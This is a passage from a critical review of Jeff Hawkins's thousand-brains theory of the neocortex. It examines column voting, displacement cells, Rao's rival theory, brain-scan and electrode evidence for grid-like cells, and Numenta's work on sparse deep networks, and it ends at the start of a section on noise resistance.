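The 2019 network can't recognise an object that has been rotated. It receives each movement already expressed in the object's own reference frame, so "up" always means towards the rim of the cup. If the cup is lying on its side, a finger moving towards the ceiling is moving across the cup, and the column needs this information before it can update the location. In 2017, Hawkins and colleagues had already listed the object's orientation among the things a column needs to predict its next location. Roux and van den Heever (2022), in *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells*, extended the 2019 network with cells that respond to orientation, so that it could recognise rotated objects.

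Hawkins now thinks that the thalamus makes the correction. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose that cells in layer 6 estimate how the object is turned relative to the sensor and send this estimate to the thalamus, which rotates both the sensation and the movement before they reach the column. They suggest one possible circuit, in which each relay cell in the thalamus receives several neighbouring inputs and the estimate determines which one it passes on. For example, in a patch of skin with one receptor in the centre and six around it, an upright ridge presses on the top, centre and bottom receptors. If the finger turns by 60 degrees, the ridge presses on the centre and a different outer pair, but each outer relay cell switches to a neighbouring input, so the cortex receives the same pattern as before.

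The 2019 network also cannot adjust for an object's size. On a cup twice as large, a three-centimetre movement covers half as much of the object. Bicanski and Burgess suggest that the brain could rescale its eye movements according to the object's estimated size, but they did not build this into their model. The 2019 network also handles only flat objects, though its designers expected the method to work in three dimensions if the cells could represent them.

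A more basic doubt is whether grid cells can do what the network requires. A module must keep many bumps active and move them all at once, but in a leading model of real grid cells, several bumps would collapse into one. Lewis and colleagues say it is an open question whether a more stable arrangement is possible, and suggest that cells might instead switch rapidly between the candidate locations.

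Neither of Numenta's simulations used real sensory data. Leadholm, Lewis and Ahmad (2021) took a step in that direction with handwritten digits in *Grid Cell Path Integration For Movement-Based Visual Object Recognition*. Their system, GridCellNet, looked at 25 patches of each image one at a time and had to recognise new examples of the digits, which differed slightly from those it had learned. When the order of the patches changed from image to image, GridCellNet did just as well, while a long short-term memory network and a method that compares each image with stored examples did much worse. With five training examples of each digit, GridCellNet needed fewer than ten patches for most of its correct answers.

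The result supports the central idea, since keeping track of location made the order irrelevant. But a conventional deep network had first learned from 54,000 labelled digits how to extract the features, so the system did not learn from five examples alone. Its competitors had the same advantage. To name the digit, GridCellNet also used the true position of the current patch within the image, which a finger in a dark box would not have. The researchers thought the long short-term memory network would probably catch up with enough examples.

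The Thousand Brains Project has since taken a simpler approach in its software, Monty. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) still describes an object as a collection of features at locations, but Monty stores the locations as ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, which are easier to inspect than simulated cells. Monty can therefore be used to test whether pairing features with locations is a good way to recognise objects, but it can't show that grid-like cells could represent those locations.

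## How would thousands of columns combine what they know?

According to the thousand-brains theory, columns combine what they know by voting. Each column keeps a set of objects that fit what it has sensed, and long sideways connections between columns help them rule out any that don't fit the other columns' evidence. Hawkins and his colleagues simulated this in 2017. They have since proposed how columns might learn that one object is part of another, how they might learn objects that move, and how the same mechanism might handle abstract ideas. These later proposals are much less developed.

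### Voting

Suppose the woman with her hand in the box now grasps the cup with three fingers. Her thumb meets a smooth curved side, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a bottle. Her index finger rests on a thin rim, which fits a cup or a bowl. Her middle finger touches a curved bar, which fits a cup or a basket. Only the cup fits all three, so she can recognise it without moving her hand.

In the theory, columns combine what they know through output cells in layers 2 and 3, which stay active for as long as the fingers are on the same object. While a person learns a cup by touch, the output cells in different columns fire together, which strengthens the connections between them. Later, each column activates the cells for every object that fits its own evidence, and these cells send signals to the matching cells in other columns. The signals only put a cell into the predicted state. Predicted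 cells that also have support from their own column's finger fire first and silence the rest.

Columns vote only on the object, because it is all they have in common. Hawkins and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 paper that each column has its own feature and its own location, so sideways connections between the cells that represent these would make no sense.

In one run of the 2017 simulation by Hawkins and colleagues, a single column needed 11 touches to recognise an object, while three connected columns needed only four. Three columns touching an object four times collect 12 sensations, about as many as the single column did, so voting made recognition faster without reducing the total amount of sensing. When the network had learned 100 objects, the average number of touches fell quickly as the researchers added columns, and with enough columns the network recognised even very similar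 objects at the first touch. Extra columns only slightly raised the number of objects the network could learn, and each one helped less than the one before.

The simulation was simpler than a real cortex, because every column was connected to every other, they all sensed the same object, and the researchers gave each column its location. If columns had to work out their own locations and voted only on the object, they couldn't always identify it. For example, the two metal bars described earlier have the same three parts in different orders. If a person puts one finger on each part, every finger feels something that occurs on both bars, so the columns couldn't tell the bars apart. The person can tell at once, because she knows which finger is on the left. The columns would therefore also have to compare positions. In the Thousand Brains Project's software, Monty, the modules exchange poses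 as well as the names of objects.

### Why the cup seems to be one thing

If the theory is right, the brain has hundreds of models of a cup, some built from vision and others from touch, rather than a single model that combines how the cup looks with how it feels. A person perceives one cup because the columns that hold these models settle on the same answer.

The theory suggests a purpose for connections that have puzzled anatomists. Some directly link the first cortical regions for sight, hearing and touch, and others join the two halves of the brain. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, argue that direct links between the senses would be of little use if those regions detected only simple features, because seeing an edge barely helps predict what a person will hear, whereas seeing a dog helps predict a bark. This argument has some force, but simple events also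 occur together. A flash and a bang often start at the same moment, and a direct link could use that timing without either region recognising an object.

Voting doesn't explain how the brain decides which columns should vote together. When a man reads a newspaper with a cup in his hand, his visual columns sense one object and his touch columns another. If they all voted together, no object would fit all their input. Something has to group the columns by object first. The 2017 simulation avoided this problem by presenting one object at a time. Voting on what each object is also doesn't explain how the man perceives a whole scene, with the newspaper to the left of the cup.

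*The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* proposes a larger role for the thalamus, as a shared workspace where many sources of knowledge post what they have found and its location. The paper suggests that the thalamus could reconcile the columns' overlapping models through the timing of rhythmic activity, but it treats the question as unsettled.

### A logo on a cup

Most objects are made of other objects. Someone who knows a company's logo and a plain cup needs only a few glances to learn a cup with the logo on it, so the brain probably links the two models it already has. In their 2019 paper, Hawkins and colleagues proposed that the brain makes this link with "displacement cells", which represent the difference between two locations.

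Each object has its own set of location codes, so any point where the logo covers the cup has both a cup code and a logo code. As long as the logo stays fixed to the cup, the difference between the two codes, called the displacement, is the same at every such point. The two small modules from the earlier example repeat every three and every four positions. If the cup's code at one point is (2, 3) and the logo's is (0, 1), subtracting the cup's code from the logo's gives −2 in both modules. That is the same as 1 in a cycle of three and 2 in a cycle of four, so the displacement is (1, 2). One step to the right, the cup's code is (0, 0) and the logo's is (1, 2), which gives the same displacement. If the factory had printed the logo one position further right, the displacement would be (0, 1) everywhere.

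One displacement therefore records where the whole logo sits on the cup. If the finger is at a known place on the cup, the column can add the displacement to get the matching place on the logo and predict what it will feel there. The letters are already part of the logo, which could also contain a picture of a cup with a logo.

The 2019 paper placed displacement cells in layer 5, among the large cells that send signals both to the movement centres and, through the thalamus, to the next cortical region. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that these cells alternate between representing a movement and representing how two objects fit together. They based this prediction mainly on the cells' connections, because nobody had recorded a displacement cell.

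A single displacement also works only for a simple placement. If the logo runs up the side of the cup, a step to the right on the cup is a step up or down on the logo, so the displacement changes with every step. Storing the logo's orientation and size as well would solve this, but it would not be enough for a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, even though people learn such cups easily too.

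### From hierarchy to heterarchy

The 2025 paper, retitled *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* when it was revised, replaces the single displacement with a separate link at every location. It also sets out a new view of how regions of the cortex work together.

Much evidence supports the textbook account, in which successive regions build up from edges to parts to whole objects. Recordings have found cells for edges at low levels and cells for faces and other objects higher up, and the connections going up differ from those coming down. But higher regions also receive some input from the thalamus directly, and regions sometimes respond at the same time instead of one after another. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay therefore call the cortex a "heterarchy", in which two regions can recognise objects in parallel and also stand in a hierarchy. They give each kind of long connection a job:

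| Connection | Route | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Layer 3 to layer 4 of the next region | Identifies the smaller object |
| Downward, narrow | Layer 6 to layer 6 of the region below | Gives the expected location on the smaller object |
| Downward, broad | Layer 6 to layer 1 of the region below | Prepares many columns for the smaller object |
| Sideways | Mostly between the same layers of different columns | Voting |
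| To the thalamus | Layer 6 to the cells that relay input to the same region and the next | Corrects for orientation |
| Motor | Layer 5 to the movement centres, with a branch through the thalamus to the next region | Moves the sensor and gives the next region a copy of the command |

Suppose the eye lands on the first letter of a logo on a cup. A column in the lower region recognises the logo, and a column in the higher region, receiving input from the same spot, recognises the cup. The lower column sends up only the logo's identity, which the higher column stores as a feature at that place on the cup. The higher column sends back a signal that the lower one learns to associate with its current location on the logo. When the eye moves, the columns link another location on the logo to one on the cup. If the logo bends, the links beyond the bend join different pairs of locations.

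Two regions are enough for objects with many levels, because the regions can move up and down the levels as attention shifts. While a person looks at a dog, the higher region represents the dog and the lower one its head. A moment later the higher region may represent the head and the lower one an eye. This requires regions that can represent more than one level of detail.

This scheme handles more kinds of object than displacement cells do, but it requires more learning, because the columns need a link for every place the eye has visited instead of one displacement for the whole logo. It is also unclear how the higher column would predict the logo at a place the eye has not visited. The explanation of orientation and size is even less developed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the thalamus works out how the logo is turned relative to the cup, but they have no detailed proposal for how.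 They call their account of size a "best guess" and say they have not tested the learning of such composite objects in a computational model.

### What the heterarchy predicts

The 2025 paper makes several testable predictions. When a person attends to a logo on a cup, neighbouring regions should represent the logo and the cup at the same time. The narrow downward connections should form synapses in layer 6 only where the two columns sense overlapping patches. Most relay cells in the thalamus should receive several strong inputs but pass on just one at a time, which neurons do not normally do.

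Another prediction concerns border ownership cells, which respond to an edge only when it belongs to an object on a particular side. If someone turns a familiar object, such a cell should keep firing even though the edge now lies at a different angle on the retina. If the cell is responding to a plain striped pattern instead, it should stop firing when the pattern turns. An earlier experiment offers some support, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

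The theory claims that even the first visual region can recognise whole objects. Experimenters have decoded complex objects from activity in primary sensory regions, but many attribute this to feedback from higher regions. Hawkins and colleagues reply that border ownership signals, which indicate which side an edge belongs to, appear too quickly for feedback alone to explain them. However, detecting border ownership is much simpler than recognising an object. Their 2019 paper suggested a more telling case, predicting that the smallest legible letters are recognised only in the first visual region because the direct input to the second region is too coarse.

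### Objects that move

A stapler is the same object open or closed, so a column must also learn how the stapler's parts can move. In 2019, Hawkins and colleagues treated the top and the base as two objects joined by a displacement. Lifting the top produces a sequence of displacements, which the column could learn with the mechanism from hierarchical temporal memory. Closing the stapler reverses the sequence. This account has the same weakness as the one for the logo, because lifting the top also rotates it, and a displacement alone doesn't include the rotation.

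Clay and colleagues listed object states and behaviours among the abilities they wanted Monty to have, using the stapler as an example. In 2025 the Thousand Brains Project outlined a different approach, in which columns store changes at locations, such as a patch of edge moving upwards, and the timing of those changes. A behaviour would then have its own model, much as a shape does, so a column could recognise the same hinge movement on a stapler and a laptop. The approach needs little new mechanism because it reuses the method for learning shapes, but it does need a signal for elapsed time, which the original sequence memory lacked.

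### From cups to mathematics and politics

Hawkins thinks the cortex uses the same method for abstract thought. The 2019 paper extends Mountcastle's argument that similar anatomy across the cortex implies a common method. By this argument, if touch relies on locations, language and other kinds of thought probably do too. A column's input could be a word or an equation that another region has recognised, and its "movement" could be a verb or a mathematical operation. To learn a subject, a column would have to find how many dimensions its space has, learn how each movement changes the location, and attach facts to locations, and thinking would then be movement through such spaces.

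Simple arithmetic fits well. Starting at 3, adding 4 and subtracting 2 gives 5 in either order, just as walking four steps forward and two back ends in the same place whichever comes first. A family tree does not fit, because the order of the moves matters. A person's mother's father and father's mother are different people, but grid cell modules that add up movements would put them at the same location. Politics is harder still, because the effect of a tax cut on a coalition depends on who proposes it and when. An analyst can place parties on a line from left to right, but it is not obvious what dimensions a space that captured these effects would have.

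The similar anatomy is a reason to look for a shared method, and grid-like signals found in regions far from the senses when people do mental tasks add some support. But a shared method need not be based on locations. The further claim that all knowledge is stored in location spaces is mostly assertion. Hawkins and colleagues concede that they are far from understanding the details, and the 2019 paper doesn't work out the space for any abstract subject. Clay and colleagues nevertheless adopted the design principle in 2024 that reference frames model everything from simple objects to "abstract concepts in society or mathematics".

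### Rao's rival theory

Rajesh Rao, who built the 1999 predictive coding model of vision with Dana Ballard, has since developed a similar theory. In *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (2024), he writes that the 1999 model ignored the basic fact that people perceive by acting. Like Hawkins, he starts from Mountcastle's idea of a common unit and from the motor output of layer 5 in almost every cortical region.

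In Rao's theory, each cortical area contains two networks. The state network estimates something hidden, such as which part of an object the eye is on, and predicts how an action will change it:

new state = *f*(old state, action)

The action network chooses the next action from the current state and sends a copy of that action to the state network. The difference between the new input and the prediction then corrects the estimate. Higher areas can change what both networks compute, so the same lower area can serve different tasks.

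Rao cites an experiment in which mice learned that pushing a lever produced a tone. When the researchers left the tone out, many cells in the auditory cortex began firing about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and their activity peaked when the tone was due. In other mice, facial movements predicted about a third of the activity of some 10,000 cells in the visual cortex, though monkeys have not shown a similar effect. These results are good evidence that signals about movement reach sensory regions, but they don't favour either theory because both need such signals.

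The theories differ more in how they use movement. In Numenta's models, grid cell modules add each movement to the current location, using the same rule for every object. Rao's *f* is a function the network learns, so "go to the maternal grandmother" can be an action with its own effect in a family tree, one of his examples. The fixed rule has an advantage with physical objects, because a network that learns its own rule might have to learn more from each new object.

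Rao and Hawkins also disagree about what the levels of the cortex hold. *A Sensory-Motor Theory of the Neocortex based on Active Predictive Coding*, which presents an earlier version of Rao's theory, proposes that higher areas hold more abstract representations that cover more space and time. Hawkins expects the same object to appear at different levels, depending on its size and on what the person attends to. Experimenters could test this by showing an animal a small, familiar object while temporarily silencing feedback from higher regions. If they could still identify the object from activity in the first visual region, that would strongly support Hawkins's view. If they could identify it only with the feedback intact, the result would better fit Rao's theory and the textbook account.

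Tests of how the cortex tracks location may be less decisive. A network that learned Rao's *f* from enough physical movement might add movements together, much as grid cells do. Finding similar cells throughout the cortex would therefore support Hawkins's theory but wouldn't rule out Rao's.

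## Does the neocortex contain grid-cell-like reference frames?

Nobody knows yet. Hawkins's theory makes three claims that need separate evidence: that the neocortex contains cells like grid cells, that every cortical column has them, and that columns use them to track locations on objects. Experiments on people and rats have found signals resembling those of grid cells in some areas of the neocortex, which is fair support for the first claim. They provide very little evidence about the other two, and no experiment has shown that columns use such signals to model objects.

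Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex are well established. Since Torkel Hafting and others in the Mosers' laboratory first described them in rats, researchers have recorded them in mice, bats, monkeys and people, according to *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024). Experiments that altered animals' sensory input and movement have linked the cells' regular spacing to path integration, though *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (2024) suggests that the brain spreads this calculation across other regions too.

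However, the theory is about the six-layered neocortex. The entorhinal cortex is older and has a thin, nearly cell-free band where the neocortex has layer 4. Hawkins thinks evolution reused the older mechanism when the neocortex appeared. That is possible, but *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) says such a clear firing pattern is rare in the association cortices, the regions that don't receive signals directly from the senses.

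### How a brain scan can hint at grid cells

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of neurons by a few seconds. It averages this activity over cubes of tissue, typically two or three millimetres wide, that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it can't show the triangular firing pattern of a single grid cell.

In 2010, Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess found an indirect way to detect grid cells. They showed in rats that some grid cells fire more when the animal faces along one of the lines of the cell's own lattice. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices that point the same way, so a whole patch of them should be slightly more active when the animal moves along those lines than between them. Three lines, 60 degrees apart, cross at each firing spot, which makes six favoured directions, so the patch's activity should rise and fall six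 times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle.

To find a person's favoured directions, researchers fit the scanner's signal to the direction of movement, *θ*:

signal = baseline + *a* cos(6*θ*) + *b* sin(6*θ*)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3. The angle whose tangent is *b*/*a* is 45 degrees, and dividing by six gives 7.5 degrees. The signal should peak at 7.5 degrees and every 60 degrees after that, and be lowest halfway between the peaks. Even pure noise gives some value for *a* and *b*, so researchers test the prediction on data they have not yet used. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, for example, describes estimating the directions from three scanning runs and testing them on a fourth. Researchers usually also check that patterns with four, five, seven or eight peaks don't appear.

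This procedure is good at ruling out chance, but it doesn't show that grid cells produced the signal. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to see what could. A triangular lattice is not enough by itself, because if the cells' lattices are evenly shifted relative to one another, their total activity is the same in every direction. Something else has to favour the six directions, and the researchers tried the three explanations that others had proposed:

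- **Directional tuning.** If cells also prefer to fire when the person moves along a lattice line, a six-fold signal appears on every kind of path.
- **Fatigue.** If cells respond less when they have just been active, a signal appears on long straight paths but not on winding ones, and its peaks fall between the lattice lines.
- **Clustering.** If neighbouring cells fire at the same places, a signal can appear, but only with far stronger clustering than experimenters have measured in rodents.

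Bin Khalid and colleagues concluded that directional tuning best explains the signal. They added that the match between cells' preferred directions and their lattices still needs confirmation, and that researchers know little about the properties of human grid cells.

They also identified a source of false signals. A winding path never covers all directions equally, and on a simulated walk of two and a half hours, this imbalance alone produced a six-fold variation of about 0.7 per cent of the cells' average activity. Scanning sessions are usually shorter than that, and the imbalance is larger on shorter walks, so experimenters have to check which directions each person took.

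The thousand-brains theory makes the scans even harder to interpret. A cube three millimetres wide covers roughly ten of Hawkins's columns. If each column had ten grid cell modules, as in one of Numenta's simulations, and their orientations were unrelated, the scanner would add up 100 six-fold patterns that peaked in different directions. They would mostly cancel, leaving about a tenth of the signal from aligned modules, which a scan could easily miss. A strong six-fold signal therefore suggests that the lattices point the same way across a large patch of tissue. Such alignment is normal in the entorhinal cortex, but one would not expect it if each column worked out its own location independently.

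### What the scans have found

Doeller, Barry and Burgess scanned 42 people as they moved around a virtual arena. The six-fold signal was strongest in the right entorhinal cortex, and people with a more coherent signal remembered locations better. The signal also appeared in parts of the neocortex, including the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and regions of the parietal and temporal lobes.

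In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens applied the method to an abstract space. They taught people which drawings of a bird went with which Christmas symbols. The birds differed only in the lengths of their necks and legs, so each bird was a point on a two-dimensional map, and a change of shape was a movement across it. If the neck and legs grew at the same rate, the movement was at 45 degrees. As people watched and imagined these changes, the scans showed a six-fold signal in much the same regions as in the virtual arena, and it was consistent in sessions more than a week apart. This is some of the best evidence for Hawkins's idea that people think about abstract subjects by moving through reference frames. But a space with two continuous measurements is a very simple case, and the experiment did not test subjects such as family trees or politics.

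Recent studies have mostly found the signal in the same places. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) reports it in 38 people navigating a social space. The researchers estimated the favoured directions in several regions, but only the estimates from the right frontal pole and part of the right entorhinal cortex matched activity elsewhere. Both matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Trying several regions makes a chance match more likely, so this result is weaker than one from a region chosen in advance.

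*A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025) reports six-fold signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the right posterior parietal cortex. In the right posterior parietal cortex, the signal rotated when the map that people had learned rotated, but more slowly than their behaviour adapted, so its rotation can't explain how they adapted quickly.

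Vision experiments come closest to the theory's picture of an eye jumping over an object, but they have concentrated on the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas. In 2018, groups led by Matthias Nau and Joshua Julian found a six-fold entorhinal signal that depended on how people's gaze moved across a screen. Staudigl, Leszczynski and colleagues (2018), in *Hexadirectional Modulation of High-Frequency Electrophysiological Activity*, found a six-fold signal in electrical activity from the same region. *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* (2025) reports it again, timed to the rapid eye movements people make when they look at a scene.

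*Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (2026) used artificial figures called Greebles, whose shapes, like those of the birds, varied along two dimensions. Among 33 people, the signal was significant in the right entorhinal cortex. These results concern how people explore pictures and shapes, but none shows that the visual regions of the neocortex track locations on their own.

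Not every study has found the signal. *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (2024) reports it in the entorhinal cortex of 19 sighted people but not in 19 people who had lost their sight early in life. Blind people are good at recognising objects by touch, so either touch doesn't depend on a six-fold entorhinal signal or the scans missed it. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (2020) reports non-hexagonal dynamics as the brain follows vowels that change gradually into one another, which also form a two-dimensional space.

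Many groups have found the signal in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex, so it is unlikely to be due to chance there. The neocortical areas that recur in these studies are far from sensory input, and several have strong connections with the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus. They may therefore receive a location signal from these older regions instead of producing their own.

### Electrodes in patients

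In 2013 researchers reported recordings of 893 cells from 14 people with severe epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures started. The patients steered through a virtual arena on a laptop to find four hidden objects. The researchers classed 14 per cent of cells in the entorhinal cortex as grid-like, and 12 per cent in the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere that anatomists class partly as neocortex. Chance would produce 5 per cent. Patterns with four-, eight- or ten-fold symmetry were no more common than chance predicts.

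This is the most direct evidence that grid-like cells exist in the human brain outside the entorhinal cortex. But if 5 per cent of cells pass the test for grid-like firing by chance, around two in five of the cingulate cells that passed are probably not grid-like. *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus* (2022) adds that human grid-like firing maps are noisier than those of rodents and are found less often.

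Larger electrodes pick up the combined rhythms of many cells. Chen, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Theta oscillations coordinate grid-like representations between ventromedial prefrontal and entorhinal cortex*, analysed recordings from 15 patients who had to remember where eight objects belonged in a virtual arena. When the patients moved fast, the strength of a rhythm of 6 to 9 cycles per second in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with their direction, with six evenly spaced peaks around the circle. The area showed no pattern with four, five, seven or eight peaks, and two neighbouring prefrontal areas showed no six-peaked pattern. The signal was clear in the later sessions, after the patients' memory had improved, but not in the earlier ones.

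Seven of the patients had electrodes in both the prefrontal and the entorhinal cortex. The favoured directions in one region predicted those in the other, and patients remembered locations better on trials when the two rhythms were more closely synchronised. This looks like a single map shared by two regions, whereas in the thousand-brains theory each column represents location separately and shares only its conclusions about objects. The result is therefore good evidence for grid-like signals in the neocortex but slight evidence against Hawkins's account of their purpose.

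### Grid cells in a rat's touch cortex

Evidence from the first sensory regions matters most to the theory, because columns there are supposed to learn objects from raw sensation. Long and Zhang (2021) reported such evidence in *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*. They recorded 2,025 cells in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical region for touch, of eight rats looking for food in a box a metre square. They classed 72 of these cells (3.6 per cent) as grid cells. Other cells fired at a single place, near a wall, or when the rat's head pointed in one direction.

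To score a cell, Long and Zhang mapped how well its firing pattern matched shifted copies of itself, then compared that map with rotated copies of itself. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150. For example, a cell with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 at 60 and 120 degrees, and a highest correlation of 0.1 at the other angles, scores 0.4. To estimate chance scores, the researchers shifted each cell's firing record along the rat's path by a random amount, 100 times. They accepted only cells that scored higher than 99 per cent of these shuffled records.

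This rule would pass about 20 of the 2,025 cells (1 per cent) by chance, so more than a quarter of the 72 may not be grid cells. Chance is less likely to explain the rest, because the proportion was above 1 per cent in all eight rats. The paper's supplementary table, *Somatosensory Spatial Cell Types*, shows between 4 and 13 grid cells in each. After the researchers trimmed the whiskers of two more rats, 17 of 461 cells still qualified.

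The small size of the box is a problem. The firing spots were on average 43 centimetres apart, so only about six would fit in a square metre, and a few scattered spots can look like a lattice by accident. Long and Zhang recorded some of the cells again in a box 1.5 metres wide, which has room for about 14 spots, and the triangular pattern continued. They also tried a stricter shuffle that moves whole firing spots around, but reported the result for only three example cells, all of which passed.

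It is also unclear where the signal comes from. When Long and Zhang moved a white card on the wall by 90 degrees, the places where the tested cells fired moved with it, although the card gave the rats nothing to feel. They think the entorhinal cortex is an unlikely source because it has few direct connections to the touch region, but they could not rule it out. They suggest that the cells may instead receive copies of movement commands from the motor cortex, and that the touch region may use them to simulate the body moving through space.

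A map of the room could come from columns that model objects. In six of the eight rats, the electrodes were in the area for the hind leg, and a hind foot mostly touches the floor. A column that modelled the floor as an object would track the foot's location on it, so its cells would fire in a lattice across the room. A general signal of the rat's location would look the same, and Long and Zhang could not separate the two because they tracked lights mounted near the animals' heads rather than the feet.

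*Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022) describes similar findings by Long and others in the rat's secondary visual cortex, where the spatial pattern persists in darkness. It calls the findings from both regions preliminary and says that the cells may also respond to sights or touches. No independent laboratory seems to have confirmed the findings. The 2024 review that lists the species with entorhinal grid cells says that nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents, so its authors either missed Long and Zhang's paper or did not accept it.

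### Does every column have them?

Hawkins claims that grid-cell-like reference frames exist throughout the neocortex, but researchers have examined only a few places in it. He generalizes from these using Mountcastle's proposal that every column carries out the same operation. If that proposal is right, good evidence of grid cells in a few columns would also be evidence for the rest; otherwise, each region needs its own test.

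The Thousand Brains Project treats the matter as settled. Clay and colleagues call the common algorithm "one of the most important discoveries about the brain", although it remains a hypothesis. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) more carefully calls it a proposal, and supports it with evidence that neighbouring neurons share inputs and connect densely with one another, and that columns throughout the cortex send signals to movement centres. These findings show that cortical regions have similar wiring, but that wiring could still support different computations.

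Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005) that the column had failed as a unifying principle for understanding the cortex. Their main example was ocular dominance columns, bands of cells in the visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye. Some species have these bands and others don't, and nobody has found a visual ability that depends on them. The bands also vary between animals of the same species and between parts of one animal's visual cortex. Horton and Adams also complained that neuroscientists had come to use "column" for almost any vertical group of cells with something in common.

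Hawkins can accept much of this. His columns don't need visible borders, and a monkey without eye-preference bands still has six layers and the same vertical connections. But if the cortex is a continuous sheet, then dividing it into 150,000 separate modellers is only a convenience, and it's harder to say what is voting. The theory would need to explain how overlapping patches of cells can hold separate models.

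Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean challenged the idea of a common cortical algorithm more directly in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014). They suggested that the cortex may have a varied set of basic operations, somewhat like a computer chip's instruction set, which different regions combine differently. This would explain why the regions look alike, since the same kinds of circuit could be set up to do different jobs.

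A 2018 genetic study by Bosiljka Tasic and her colleagues fits either view. It compared the genes active in cells from a visual area and a motor-planning area of the mouse cortex. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals over long distances, occurred in only one. Hawkins could reasonably reply that neurons that send signals to different places need different genes even if they do the same calculation. The rewired ferrets, whose hearing region learned to respond to lines, also show that input matters a great deal, though their new visual cells were cruder than normal ones. No experiment has shown that one algorithm can do the work of every region.

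Different parts of the cortex probably share some methods, but strict uniformity is unproven. This is too weak a basis to conclude that columns throughout the cortex have grid cells.

### Do columns use them to model objects?

The evidence is thinnest for the kind of cell the theory requires, one in a sensory column whose firing depends on where its patch of skin or retina is on a particular object. Every grid-like signal described above instead tracks a person's or animal's location in a room, the movement of the gaze, or a position in a learned space of shapes or ideas.

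At least some neocortical cells represent locations relative to an object. In 1995 Carl Olson and Sonya Gettner recorded cells in the supplementary eye field, a part of the monkey's frontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Some cells fired when the monkey was about to look at a particular end of a bar, such as the left end, wherever the bar was on the screen. But these cells lacked the repeating firing pattern of grid cells, and a preference for one end of a bar is much simpler than a detailed model of a cup.

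The most informative experiment would record from a small patch of touch cortex while an animal explored an object that the researchers could move. For example, a monkey in the dark could slide one fingertip over a familiar board with several identical bumps, while fine probes recorded hundreds of cells through all six layers. A cell that responds to texture should fire at every bump, but a cell that tracks location should fire only at certain places on the board, whatever the finger feels there.

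The researchers would then shift and turn the board. Cells that track location on the object should keep firing at the same places on it, even though those places have moved relative to the room and the monkey's body. If the cells are like grid cells, their firing places should be regularly spaced. Two cells that fire a fixed distance apart on one board should also fire the same distance apart on another, as entorhinal grid cells do when a rat moves to a new room. A patch of cortex that serves a different finger should represent a different location at the same moment.

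If all this held, the researchers could silence the entorhinal cortex and repeat the test. If the pattern survived, that would strongly suggest that the columns work out locations themselves, and its disappearance would suggest that they depend on this older region. If patch after patch responded only to texture, pressure and finger position, Hawkins would have to argue that columns represent locations in some other way, and the discovery of grid cells would no longer be a reason to believe him.

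## What did Numenta gain by bringing sparsity and dendrites to deep learning?

From 2019, Numenta's researchers added two features of their model neuron, sparse activity and dendrites that respond to context, to ordinary deep networks. These networks handled noise better, ran much faster on specialised chips and forgot less when learning several tasks. The evidence comes mostly from small laboratory tests, and Numenta's attempt to sell the speed gains seems to have had little effect on how companies run AI.

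The researchers trained these networks by backpropagation, which they had avoided in hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The networks contain no columns or reference frames and don't move sensors, so the results can't be used to judge whether the thousand-brains theory is right.

### Few connections and few active units

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, one for each connection strength, or weight. If 90 per cent of the weights are zero (weight sparsity), only 100,000 multiplications are needed. If 90 per cent of the inputs are also zero because few units in the layer below are active (activation sparsity), only 10,000 are needed, or 1 per cent of the original work.

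The brain is even sparser. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of neocortical neurons fire for any given input, and that the density of local connections is often below 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a network with those levels of sparsity would need about one in 1,000 of the multiplications in a dense network.

These savings are hard to get on ordinary chips, which are fast because they fetch long runs of neighbouring numbers from memory and multiply many pairs at once. In a sparse layer the non-zero numbers are scattered, so the chip has to store their positions and look each one up. Sparse activity is harder to handle than sparse weights, because the weights are fixed after training but the active units change with every input. The chip must find the active units each time and match them to the non-zero weights.

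Hunter and colleagues measured how much of the expected saving from sparsity is lost in practice by multiplying tables of numbers on a modern processor with Intel's software. Setting 96 per cent of one table to zero should have cut the work 25-fold, but the calculation ran only about twice as fast. Making both tables that sparse should have cut the work 625-fold, but gave no speed-up. Forcing the non-zero numbers into small blocks raised the speed-up to almost six-fold. At lower levels of sparsity, the software for sparse tables was slower than ordinary multiplication.

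### Resistance to noise

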